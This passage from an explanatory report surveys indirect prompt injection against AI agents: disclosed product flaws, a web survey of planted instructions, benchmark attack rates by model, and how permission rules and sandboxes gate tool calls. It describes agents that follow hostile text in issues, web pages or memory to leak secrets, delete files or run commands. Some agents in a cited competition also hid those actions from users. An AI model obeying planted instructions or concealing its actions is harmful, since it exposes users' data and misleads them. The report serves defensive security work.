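Meged said the faults were in the harness and called prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" in an interview for Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. The harness approved a command because it only read data, then published the output on the public discussion page because the workflow sent its output there. Each decision was reasonable alone, but together they exposed a secret to anyone who could open the page. The approval was too broad because it didn't depend on where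 the output would go.

Anthropic paid Meged for his reports and issued several patches. He says each patch closed the hole he had reported, but that he later found others. He proposes that the harness check again when one component uses another's output, so that output judged safe to read isn't assumed safe to publish.

Google's Gemini CLI had a simpler problem. A maintainer could list the few shell commands it was allowed to run, and Google recommended a strict list for workflows that handle issues from strangers. But in the mode that approves tool calls automatically, the program ignored the detailed limits, so allowing a single harmless command allowed any command. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of Google's security advisory, credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security and gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10.0.

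Google published the advisory on 24 April 2026 and fixed the flaw in version 0.39.1, which applies the list in automatic mode too. The same release stopped Gemini CLI from trusting a project's folder and loading settings from it when running without a person present. Before that, a stranger's proposed change could have included settings that Gemini CLI would load. Google warned that some workflows depended on the old behavior and might now fail without an error message.

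Meged described a weakness in workflows that use OpenAI's Codex. Codex runs in a sandbox that protects certain files, but when several stages share a folder, a later stage can treat what an earlier one wrote there as trusted.

Noma Security disclosed a related leak on 6 July 2026 in GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents in this way. Vaughan (2026) reports in *GitLost and the Agentic Workflow Injection Threat* that an outsider could obtain data from private repositories by opening one public issue. The attack works like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated about thirteen months earlier, except that no user has to ask the agent to look at the issue.

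### The cases compared

| Case | What the user had approved | Where the hostile text sat | What ran | Gate that was missing or too broad | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins, 2023 | Two plugins, one with access to email | A web page | An email read, then a web request that leaked the summary | No approval between plugins | Zapier added a confirmation; OpenAI published guidance |
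| GitHub MCP server, 2025 | Access to the account, with "Always Allow" | A public issue | Reads of private repositories, then a public pull request | A standing grant, and credentials for every repository | Invariant Labs judged that GitHub could not fix it alone |
| Cursor, 2025 | Slack tools, for a summary | A public Slack channel | A change to a settings file, which started a program | No effective approval before the change | Cursor fixed it |
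| Claude Desktop, 2026 | A calendar tool and a command-running tool | A calendar event | Commands on the user's computer | No prompt, by LayerX's account; a grant to skip prompts, by Anthropic's | Anthropic declined to change it |
| Repository workflows, 2026 | A workflow that runs an agent on outsiders' submissions | An issue or a proposed change | Shell commands, which in Anthropic's repository exposed credentials | Separate approvals for reading and publishing (Anthropic); an unenforced command list (Google) | Anthropic and Google issued patches |

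In every case the model proposed a call that the user hadn't asked for, but the documented fixes all changed the software around the model. Zapier, Cursor and Google each added a missing check. This pattern partly reflects how vendors write security advisories. They can list a corrected permission rule with a version number, but a new model that proposes fewer bad calls doesn't count as a fix for a particular flaw. The table also includes only successful attacks, because researchers rarely publish attempts that a model ignored or a gate stopped. The cases therefore show where gates have failed, but not how often.

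### CoreBreak: tool calls without a model

In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a set of flaws they call CoreBreak at the Black Hat security conference. They found that agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel could run a tool call that no model had generated. Data formatted as a tool call reached the part of the harness that executes calls, and the harness handled it like a real one.

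The three companies' flaws required different kinds of access (The Hacker News, 2026). A logged-in user of AWS's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, could include a tool call in a request, and the service would run it "without model mediation" (AWS, *CVE-2026-18830*, 2026). In Google's Agent Development Kit, an attacker who could alter a session's record could forge a person's approval of a sensitive call. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail*, the US government's entry on the flaw, attributes this partly to a missing check that the tool belonged to the agent. In Vercel's packages, hostile code already inside the agent's sandbox could pass for an approved helper program and use tools outside the sandbox.

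Several of these attacks never involved the model, so a more resistant model would not have helped, and system prompt instructions and output filters had no effect. Capability gating, the decision about which tools an agent has, still limited the damage. AWS noted that an attacker could use only the tools configured for that agent.

CoreBreak is a clear example of the fault that Mellafe Zuvic describes, in which a runtime checks the form of a call but not whether it is authorized. Unlike in the five earlier cases, an attacker who can only write a support ticket or a calendar entry can't exploit these flaws without further access to the session, the service or the sandbox.

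The fixes check where each call came from. Google's kit now compares an approval with the tool and arguments in the original call. Vercel's kit accepts a request only if it matches a one-time authorization linked to something the model proposed. AWS rejects tool calls that arrive in a user's final message.

AWS did not make the same change to Strands, the open-source software that the researchers say the AgentCore harness is built on. Ingber and Ivgi say AWS told them that this behavior is the customer's responsibility under its "shared responsibility" model, in which AWS secures its service and customers secure what they build. AWS instead added a documentation page telling developers never to let outsiders shape an agent's message history. The Hacker News confirmed that the code was still in Strands on 5 August. AWS's position is defensible because an application that builds the history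 itself is not exposed, but it relies on every developer having read the page. Anthropic's answer to LayerX was similar, as both companies left the decisive choice to whoever set up the agent.

### Attacks in the wild

Google's threat intelligence staff searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month, to find out whether anyone outside research is attempting indirect prompt injection. They looked for phrases common in known injections, used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and then reviewed the results by hand. They filtered the matches because most were harmless, often articles and research papers about prompt injection.

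Much of what remained was mild. Some site owners had hidden joke instructions telling visiting AI systems to change their tone. Others tried to add useful context to AI summaries, get their business recommended over competitors, or keep AI agents away. A small number of pages contained instructions meant to steal data, and some contained instructions for the visitor's agent to delete the files on the user's machine. Google judged even these to be mostly experiments and pranks by individual site owners, and found few signs of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

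The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no counts with that figure, so readers can't tell whether the increase was a handful of pages or thousands. The figure also covers only attempts. An agent with a tool worth misusing may never have read a given page in the archive, and the survey doesn't report whether any model proposed a call in response or any gate allowed one.

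Two limits of the method probably make the threat look cruder than it is. A search for well-known phrases misses careful attackers, who would avoid them. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login and most social media, so it would not include a message in a company's Slack or an entry in someone's calendar. Google acknowledged both limits. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because a hijacked agent can now do more and attackers can use agents to automate their own work.

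There is little evidence that attackers have exploited the product flaws against real victims. The US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation of the Cursor flaw as "none" in MITRE's record on 5 August 2025, four days after Aim Labs published the flaw. According to The Hacker News, the notices for CoreBreak don't address whether it was exploited. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks occurred, because a successful attack may leave only the record of an authorized agent using an authorized tool.

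## How do model families differ in obeying instructions found in tool results?

The product cases show that models sometimes propose a call a stranger requested, but a demonstration needs only one success. To compare models, researchers have to repeat the attack many times. Most of their tests have no approval gate, so the results estimate how often a model proposes the call.

### Why models obey

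The model receives the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the user's request, any saved memories and the tool results as one sequence of tokens. The harness marks where each part begins, so in Priya's shop the ticket would be labeled as a tool result. The model may give less weight to text after such a label, but the label is also made of tokens and can't prevent the ticket from influencing the next call.

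Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested whether models internally represent where text comes from. Leong trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on four models with publicly available weights. The probes distinguished system, user, retrieved and memory text with 97.5% to 100% accuracy. These figures come from the version of 20 October 2026, which withdraws the headline claims of the first version.

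The probes' accuracy fell to chance when Leong removed the markers. With the markers present, it was close to perfect even at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, so the probes may have been detecting only the formatting. A further test on two models varied the source and the wording separately, but both models' results were uninterpretable under a rule set in advance. The markers are therefore detectable inside the model, but there is no good evidence that the model represents who has authority or that the information about sources affects its tool calls.

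Telling a model to check an instruction's source can help a lot or not at all. Leong put a forged administrative notice that asked for files to be deleted in an agent's memory, and told ten models to look for fabricated authority before acting. GPT-5.4 deleted files in all 150 trials without this instruction and in none with it. GPT-4.1-mini deleted them in 6 of 150 trials under one version of the instruction and in all 150 under a longer version, which ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request.

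Developers also try to teach models which sources to obey. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described an *instruction hierarchy*, in which they train a model on conflicting instructions and reward it for putting the system prompt first, the user second and text from tools last. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini to ignore instructions planted by an automated attacker and carry out the user's original request.

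This training makes the unwanted call less likely, but the model still chooses its next action based on the whole sequence. Users want the agent to follow some instructions in tool results, so the model has to judge which ones serve the request. An attacker can write text that makes this judgment harder.

### How often models propose the call

InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks from 2024, popularized planting instructions in simulated tool results and counting how often agents follow them. A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as models improve. GPT-5.2, for example, resisted nearly all of AgentDojo's injected instructions, but Choi and colleagues' false data often misled it.

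*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that offered $40,000 in prizes for new attacks. The security firm Gray Swan ran it with AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

In one scenario, an agent was checking a user's inbox for urgent messages. The participant wrote part of one email and tried to make the agent mark an email about an important contract deadline as read. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which tool call they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

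In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. Software checked the action, and a model judged the answer. Participants succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that called tools, 3.13% against agents that operated a computer screen and 2.51% against coding agents. Overall, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

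Counting only the harmful actions that a model also hid makes the gap between those two models look larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 hid it in only about a quarter of cases, so its 0.5% rate corresponds to harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini therefore took the harmful action about eight times as often as Claude, while the rates that require hiding it differ about seventeenfold. In Priya's shop, the customer records would go out whether or not the agent mentioned it afterwards.

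*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in October, gave an agent with a shell 40 longer tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a service. The researchers wrote 56 attacks, with aims such as stealing credentials or creating an administrator account, and planted them in files, file names, settings and terminal output. The agent had one broad tool, as in the version of Priya's shop with no ticket reader, so the test measures whether it acted on a stranger's instruction, not whether it called a second tool.

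Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without added defenses, a model acting as judge found that the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions in 19.6% of runs on average. Fixed checks for physical traces of the attack, such as a stolen file or changed credentials, gave 15.4%. The results for nine of the models show how much the two measures can differ:

| Model | Attack success, model judge | Attack success, fixed checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
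|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17.6% | 15.3% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
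| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |

GPT-5 often treated the planted instruction as a step it had to complete before the user's task, then finished both. A user who checked only whether the task was done would usually have found nothing wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed far fewer planted instructions, but the share of tasks it completed fell by 22.4 percentage points under attack, so an attacker who wanted only to disrupt the shop's work could still succeed.

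Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks safest by the judge's measure, at 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading that figure as resistance. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed only moderately with human reviewers and tended to miss successful attacks. A panel of three models agreed with the reviewers much more closely. No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs, so users can't expect an agent to tell them when it finds something suspicious.

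Mellafe Zuvic's June 2026 sweep of 27 models produced much higher rates. An attack counted as successful if the model attempted an unauthorized call or produced a planted marker proving it had followed the instruction. A sandbox prevented any real payment or leak. The average success rate was 60.3% for 12 low-cost models, the kind a business might use for high-volume work, and 18.9% for 15 flagship models.

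Those rates are high partly because the planted text presented the unauthorized action as part of the user's task. In separate trials, Mellafe Zuvic compared this framing with a crude request for the same action. The framing raised the success rate from 28.3% to 100% for GLM-4.7, from 2.7% to 45.9% for Mistral Large and from zero to 57.1% for Gemma 3 12B. A test that used only crude requests would have given Gemma a perfect score. Latam-GPT's rate also rose in English, but in Spanish it fell from 24% to 4%.

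All of these attacks come from one author's collection, and each agent had only one turn. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the two averages. But the finding about framing fits what GPT-5 did in INFUSE, and it helps explain why the competition's participants could successfully attack every model even though their target actions were always related to the agent's task.

### What developers report about their own models

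The independent studies mostly tested models that developers have since replaced. For newer models, the main evidence comes from the developers, who choose which tests to publish and sometimes run them with safeguards outside the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the company's most robust model to prompt injection so far. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect injections that its model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, about an 18-fold drop in the failure rate. Astra scored 99.99% on the instruction hierarchy tests, in which a user tries to override instructions from the system prompt or developer.

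An outside test showed a smaller improvement. Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected attacks from its competitions against a version of Astra with safeguards on. The estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a threefold reduction. The two tests use different measures, so the size of the improvement isn't strictly comparable between them. But OpenAI's tests rely on GPT-Red, the automated attacker approach that it also uses in training, so outside attacks are probably the better check of how Astra would handle unfamiliar attacks.

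Anthropic reports a 2.0% attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra also involves Gray Swan and 15 attempts, but the attacks and safeguards may have differed, so the two figures don't establish that Opus 5 resists injection better.

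The number of attempts matters because an attacker can send Priya more than one ticket. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Opus 4.5 apparently withstood repeated attacks in some scenarios and failed quickly in others, so its average rate is a poor guide to the risk in any one job.

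The same model can also behave very differently with different kinds of tools. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports, no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

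Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* defines success more narrowly. An attack has to extract a user's sensitive information from conversations the attacker hasn't seen. A model could make many other unauthorized calls that wouldn't count under this definition.

### Does the developer explain the difference?

In the competition, attacks succeeded clearly less often against Claude and GPT models than against most of the others. General ability doesn't explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its ability.

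INFUSE supports this for Claude but not for OpenAI. The five OpenAI models in the benchmark range from 8.4% to 33.8% and average 19.6%, the same as the average for all 19 models. GPT-5 took the harmful action in only about 1% to 3% of attempts in the competition, yet it had the fourth-highest rate in INFUSE. In the competition, GPT-5 ran with extended reasoning off and had one turn, while INFUSE used long tasks in which a planted instruction could pass for a necessary step. Either difference might explain the higher rate, and neither study separates them.

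Claude's advantage depends on what the injected text says. In Leong's tests, Anthropic's models deleted nothing in more than 2,400 trials with a notice that explicitly claimed false authority, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted files in 69.3% of trials with a different form of attack. Leong also tried a casual request, supposedly from a colleague, that claimed no authority but gave a reason for deleting the files. All ten models tested, including two Claude models, followed it in 71 to 150 of 150 trials, depending on the model.

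The casual request is a weaker test of security than it may seem, because nothing in the agent's instructions prohibited deletion, but it still came from an unverified record in the agent's memory. A model that resists a forged order from an administrator may still comply with a casual request from a made-up coworker, so Priya couldn't rely on it to refuse a politely worded request in a ticket.

### Are larger and more expensive models safer?

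The best evidence for an effect of cost comes from two models in the same product line. In Mellafe Zuvic's sweep, the cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted the unauthorized action in 98% of trials, while a preview of the flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The models share a developer and a version number, so neither the developer nor a large difference in age is likely to explain the gap. Flash-Lite also had the highest rate in INFUSE, which used different attacks and a different harness.

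The averages for low-cost and flagship models are weaker evidence. The low-cost group includes GPT-4o-mini, which attempted the action in every trial and is much older than most of the flagships, so the effects of price and age are hard to separate. Mellafe Zuvic also notes that both groups contain models with unusually high rates.

Other comparisons give mixed results on whether larger models are more resistant. In the competition, attack success rates for the three Claude 4.5 models fell as size and price rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. But when Anthropic tested the same models in a browser without added safeguards, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Haiku (12.0%) than against Sonnet (13.8%). In INFUSE, the larger Llama and Gemma models resisted more attacks than the smaller ones, but attacks succeeded about a third as often against GPT-5 Nano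 as against GPT-5. Qwen2.5-32B did worse than both Qwen2.5-14B and the much smaller, newer Qwen3-4B.

More capable models had only slightly lower attack success rates on average. The correlation between attack success and general test scores was −0.28 in INFUSE and −0.31 in the competition, and the latter could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). General test scores would therefore be of little use for choosing a safe model.

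Greater ability can raise or lower the rate at which a model follows planted instructions. A stronger model may be better at recognizing that an instruction doesn't belong to the user's task, but it is also better at carrying out a complicated instruction once it has accepted it. GPT-3.5-Turbo had half of GPT-4o-mini's rate in INFUSE, but it completed only 17.5% of ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed because the model couldn't complete them. GPT-5.4 is more encouraging because it completed as many ordinary tasks as GPT-5 and followed fewer planted instructions by either measure.

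INFUSE also found that models that typically took more steps to finish an ordinary task had higher attack success rates. Within any one model, however, attacks were no more likely to succeed in longer runs. The pattern may therefore reflect some other difference between the models, rather than longer runs giving an attack more chances to work.

### Do newer models resist better?

A developer's newer flagship models usually resist instructions in tool results better than its older ones. In Google's email test, one adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Leong found the same tendency across developers' models when testing them with a forged notice.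 OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for their 2026 models also suggest improvement.

The rerun probably exaggerates Gemini's progress. Participants wrote some of those attacks to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none to beat Gemini 3 Pro. The competition's organizers also share successful attacks with the developers, who can use them in training. A later model might therefore resist the old attacks better than new ones, and only a new round of attacks could show the difference.

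INFUSE shows that a newer model can be less resistant to planted instructions than its predecessor. Among the cheaper models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed 17.6% of these instructions, while the preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed 41.9%. The newer model also completed far more ordinary tasks, so Google seems to have made this line more useful without making it correspondingly resistant.

The size of the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 depends on the scoring method. The attack success rate fell from 26.3% to 12.6% when scored by the model judge, but only from 25.8% to 19.6% when scored by the fixed checks.

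It is therefore reasonable to expect a newer flagship model to resist instructions in tool results better than an older flagship from the same developer. The evidence doesn't support the same assumption for cheap models. A company that moves its ticket queue to one to save money may greatly increase the rate of proposed unapproved tool calls, even if it doesn't change any permissions.

### Why rates from different studies don't compare

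Published rates for Claude Opus 4.5 range from 0.5% to 63%:

| Rate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Attempts by competition participants that caused harm and, in most scenarios, hid it | Dziemian and colleagues |
| 1.4% | Attacks in a browser, with Anthropic's improved safeguards | Anthropic |
| 2.5% | A rerun of attacks that had beaten at least one model in the competition | Dziemian and colleagues |
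| 4.7% | One strong attack | The Decoder |
| 8.0% | Attacks in a browser, with no added safeguards | Anthropic |
| 33.6% | At least one success in ten strong attacks | The Decoder |
| 63% | At least one success in 100 strong attacks | The Decoder |

All seven results can be correct. The competition counted every attempt, including early experiments that participants never submitted for judging, while the rerun used only attacks that had already worked somewhere. Much of a product's resistance can also come from outside the model, as Anthropic's two browser figures show. With the improved safeguards, attack success rates for Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 all fell to between 1.4% and 2.4%, leaving little difference between them.

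The choice of attacks can favor some models over others. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Because most of its attacks had been aimed at weaker models, the rerun was an easier test for a strong model than a set of attacks written to beat that model.

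Even with the same model, attack and trial, the result can depend on the scoring rule. Leong gave agents two memory records, one protecting a project folder and one telling them to clean up files. The second record came in 50 different wordings, none of which named a folder. Leong's 14,294 valid trials covered 29 models, and the average for those models depends on which deletions count:

| What counts as a success | Average rate | Models above 5% |
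|---|---|---|
| A call that names the protected folder | 1.21% | 4 of 29 |
| A call that would delete the protected folder, including by deleting a folder that contains it | 12.9% | 13 of 29 |
| Any delete call | 20.2% | 16 of 29 |

Leong chose the narrowest rule before collecting the data and added the middle one afterwards. The narrowest rule missed most of the harm it was meant to detect, much as a test of Priya's agent would if it counted an email with one customer's record but ignored an email with the whole customer database. That weakens the usual reason for preferring a rule fixed in advance, which is that researchers can make a later choice fit the results.

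The agents' own accounts support the middle rule. Two model judges read what the agents wrote in trials where they deleted a containing folder. In 94.4% of those trials, both judges agreed that the agent reported deleting the workspace, a containing folder or all files. The deletions were simulated, so the rule measures what the calls would probably have done, not observed damage.

The rule also affects the rates for individual models. The rate for GPT-4.1-nano rises from about 6% under the narrowest rule to 39.6% under the middle one. Under the narrowest rule, o4-mini seems almost immune at 0.8%, but its rate rises to 12.0% under the middle one.

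The instructions and software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. INFUSE tested a set of tasks and attacks with an average attack success rate of 58.2%. Adding an explicit warning to the prompt not to follow planted instructions reduced the rate to 14.3%, while labeling each tool result with its source reduced it by 32.5 percentage points. These results come from five models on especially vulnerable tasks, so the reductions would probably be smaller elsewhere.

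Leong found that the arrangement of messages can reverse which of two models is more vulnerable. One arrangement ended with the tool result and the other with a user message, and there were also some differences in format. The same set of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 19.2% of the time when the tool result came last and 54.8% of the time when the user message came last. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the success rate fell from 28.8% to 5.2%.

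Nguyen and colleagues also replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, keeping the model and task the same, and only 22.4% worked again. Some would probably have failed even in the original harness, because models don't respond identically each time. In the competition, successful attacks often failed when the organizers reran them on the same model. But an attack success rate from a bare research harness is a poor estimate of the same model's rate in a commercial product.

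Leong's study records two more ways to misread a result of zero deletions. In one experiment, all 500 GPT-5.5 trials ended in a technical error that the software recorded as a decision not to delete, so the model appeared to have resisted every attack. When Leong repeated the trials properly, the model still made no deletions. In one message arrangement, Gemini 3 Flash Preview also made no deletions under attack, but it carried out none of 50 deletions that the user had authorized, so its result does not show that it could tell an attacker's instruction from the user's.

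## How do permission systems decide whether a tool call may run?

Even models that resist injected instructions sometimes propose a call that a stranger requested, so the user's safety often depends on how the harness decides which calls to run. Most harnesses combine a list of available tools, written rules and a person who answers approval prompts. Some add a sandbox, which limits what a command can do while running.

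### Having a tool and being allowed to make this call

Capability gating determines which tools an agent has. *Per-call authorization* checks each call as the agent makes it and decides whether it may run with those arguments. If Priya's agent has a refund tool, capability gating already lets it issue refunds, so only per-call authorization can stop it from sending one to the wrong person.

Suppose a customer returns a €40 coffee grinder and the model proposes this call:

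`issue_refund(order = "5127", amount = 40.00, account = "acct_8841")`

The framework compares the call with the tool's *schema*, which lists the fields the tool needs and the type of each value. The order is text, the amount is a number and the account has the right prefix, so the call passes. If a stranger's ticket has led the model to fill in the stranger's account, the call still passes, because both account numbers have the same format. To tell the accounts apart, the harness needs a fact from outside the call, such as which account paid for order 5127, and must get it from a place the model can't write to. Otherwise the model supplies "both the action and the authorization fact", as Mellafe Zuvic puts it.

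Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which establishes whether the request may go ahead. A valid token shows the payment service that the request came from the shop's agent, but not that anyone at the shop wanted the payment. In their model, whether a call may run depends on the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target and arguments, the scope of what the user delegated, the session, and the evidence of where the request came from. The rules in today's coding agents mostly cover the operation and its arguments.

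### Allow, ask and deny

People tire of being prompted before every tool call, so coding agents let users set rules for some calls in advance. An allow rule lets a matching call run without a prompt, an ask rule always prompts the user, and a deny rule blocks the call. A call can match several conflicting rules, and products differ in which one they apply.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. According to Anthropic, narrower rules get no priority, so if a user denies every command of a cloud provider's program, allowing one harmless command has no effect. Docker's agent software checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules, according to its *Permissions* documentation. In Gemini CLI, each rule has a priority number and the highest-priority match wins, according to Google's *Policy engine*. An administrator's rules outrank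 the user's, which outrank the built-in ones. Gemini CLI also has a level for project-specific rules, but Google warned in August 2026 that it didn't work.

According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex has a trial system of permission profiles in which the rule with the more specific file path takes precedence. A user can deny access to a documents folder and then allow access to one folder inside it. In Claude Code, the rule denying the documents folder would block both. Someone who expects one product to follow the other's rules may leave a file exposed.

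Rules can also check a call's arguments. In Claude Code, a deny or ask rule can match a single argument of a built-in tool, but an allow rule can't, because a call with one acceptable argument may still be unsafe. For an MCP tool, the user can match an argument only with a deny rule on the command line. A shop could therefore block refunds to a known bad account, but it couldn't use these rules to allow refunds only to accounts it had verified.

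The shop would need a *hook* for that, a program of its own that Claude Code runs before each call. A hook can block a call, but its approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule, according to Anthropic. A *mod*, another kind of add-on, can override a deny rule if the computer has no organization-managed settings and the user hasn't signed in with a business account.

A *permission mode* sets how the harness handles calls it would otherwise ask about. Claude Code prompts the user in Manual mode, sends the calls to an automatic reviewer in auto mode, refuses them in dontAsk mode, and runs them in bypassPermissions mode. Anthropic recommends bypassPermissions only inside an isolated container or virtual machine. Gemini CLI turns "ask" into "deny" when it runs without a person present. Refusal is the safer default for the repository workflows where nobody sees a prompt, but any task that needs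 the refused call will fail.

Claude Desktop applies Claude Code's denials more broadly than its approvals. In the app's Cowork sessions, Claude runs shell commands through a separate tool. A Claude Code rule that denies the whole shell also blocks that tool, but a rule that allows shell commands doesn't approve it. Organizations can set a claude.ai connector, which links Claude to an outside service, to "ask". Where that setting reaches Claude Code, Claude Code prompts the user on every call to the connector's tool, even if the user has allowed the tool or chosen to bypass prompts.

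### One command after a web page

Suppose Sam, who maintains the shop's website, uses Claude Code in Manual mode with three rules:

- deny `git push *`
- allow page fetches from docs.example.com
- allow `npm test *`

The asterisk stands for any text. npm is a program that runs a JavaScript project's scripts and installs packages written by other people. Sam asks the agent why a test is failing, and the agent fetches a page from the documentation site, which the second rule allows. A stranger has added a comment to the page telling agents to install a certain package. The model then proposes an `npm install` command for that package.

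The middle column below shows what happens with Sam's original rules. In the last column, Sam has widened the third rule to `npm *`, perhaps to stop prompts about other npm scripts.

| Check | `npm test *` allowed | `npm *` allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rules | No match | No match |
| Ask rules | None | None |
| Allow rules | No match | Match |
| Result | Claude Code prompts Sam | The command runs |

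Installing a package can run its author's code, so the wider rule could let the stranger run a program on Sam's computer. If Sam keeps the wider rule but adds an ask rule for `npm install *`, Claude Code prompts Sam again, because it checks ask rules before allow rules. Under Docker's order, the allow rule would match first and the command would run.

Neither set of rules distinguishes a stranger's request from the user's, and Priya's saved email rule doesn't either. To tell them apart, a harness would need provenance labels, which record the source of each piece of data.

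The rules also match the text of a command, but a differently written command can often run the same program. Anthropic warns that a deny rule blocks the form of the command that the model usually writes and isn't a security boundary around the program. It recommends a sandbox to limit file and network access.

### File and network sandboxes

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default runs commands in a sandbox where they can write only to the current project and temporary folders and cannot access the network. The operating system enforces these limits. In Sam's case, npm would need the network to download the package, so Codex would ask for approval even though Sam had never written a rule about npm.

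Some folders inside the project stay read-only, including the one that holds Codex's settings. This guards against the kind of flaw researchers found in Cursor in 2025, where an agent could start a program by editing a settings file.

Codex has separate settings for the sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can do, and the approval policy, which controls whether the agent stops to ask for approval. With approvals set to "never", the agent doesn't ask, but a read-only sandbox still limits it to reading files. If the user combines "never" with what OpenAI calls full access, neither a prompt nor a sandbox limits the agent's commands.

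Claude Code restricts file access through both permission rules and a sandbox. According to the University of Vermont's guide for its staff and students, the sandbox applies to shell commands and any programs they start, but not to the built-in file reader. A deny rule stops the file reader but not a script that opens the file itself, so keeping a password file from the agent requires both a deny rule and the sandbox. Users can't override a deny rule that an administrator has set, but they can widen what the sandbox lets commands read.

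Network sandboxes usually restrict which destinations a command can reach. Codex, for example, can limit commands to a list of approved sites, but a command could still send private files to an approved site that accepts uploads. By default, Codex's web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages. OpenAI says this lowers the exposure to injected text but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

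A sandbox on Priya's computer also can't stop a remote service from sending an email once the harness has passed on the request. For remote tools like this, the harness has to decide whether to allow a call before sending it.

### What MCP requires

Agents reach many remote tools through MCP, whose specification mixes requirements with recommendations. The November 2025 version, since replaced by a July 2026 version, says applications "must" get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool. But this "must" is lowercase, and the specification treats only capitalized keywords as binding. The rule also appears in a list of principles that, according to the specification, the protocol itself can't enforce. The detailed rules for tools say that a person *should* always be able to refuse a call, and that applications should show users the arguments before sending them and ask for confirmation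 of sensitive operations.

The November 2025 version is stricter about *annotations*, the labels a tool's developer uses to describe its behavior, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Applications must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A developer can wrongly label a tool read-only, either maliciously or by mistake.

Using a label to add a prompt carries little risk. Codex always asks before calling a tool labeled destructive, even if the tool is also labeled read-only, so a false "destructive" label only adds an unnecessary prompt. Docker's software also uses labels to relax its checks. It classes calls to tools labeled read-only as safe, so a false read-only label could remove a prompt that the user needed.

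Even an accurate read-only label doesn't make a call harmless, as the 2023 attack through Zapier's plugin showed.

### What agent frameworks check by default

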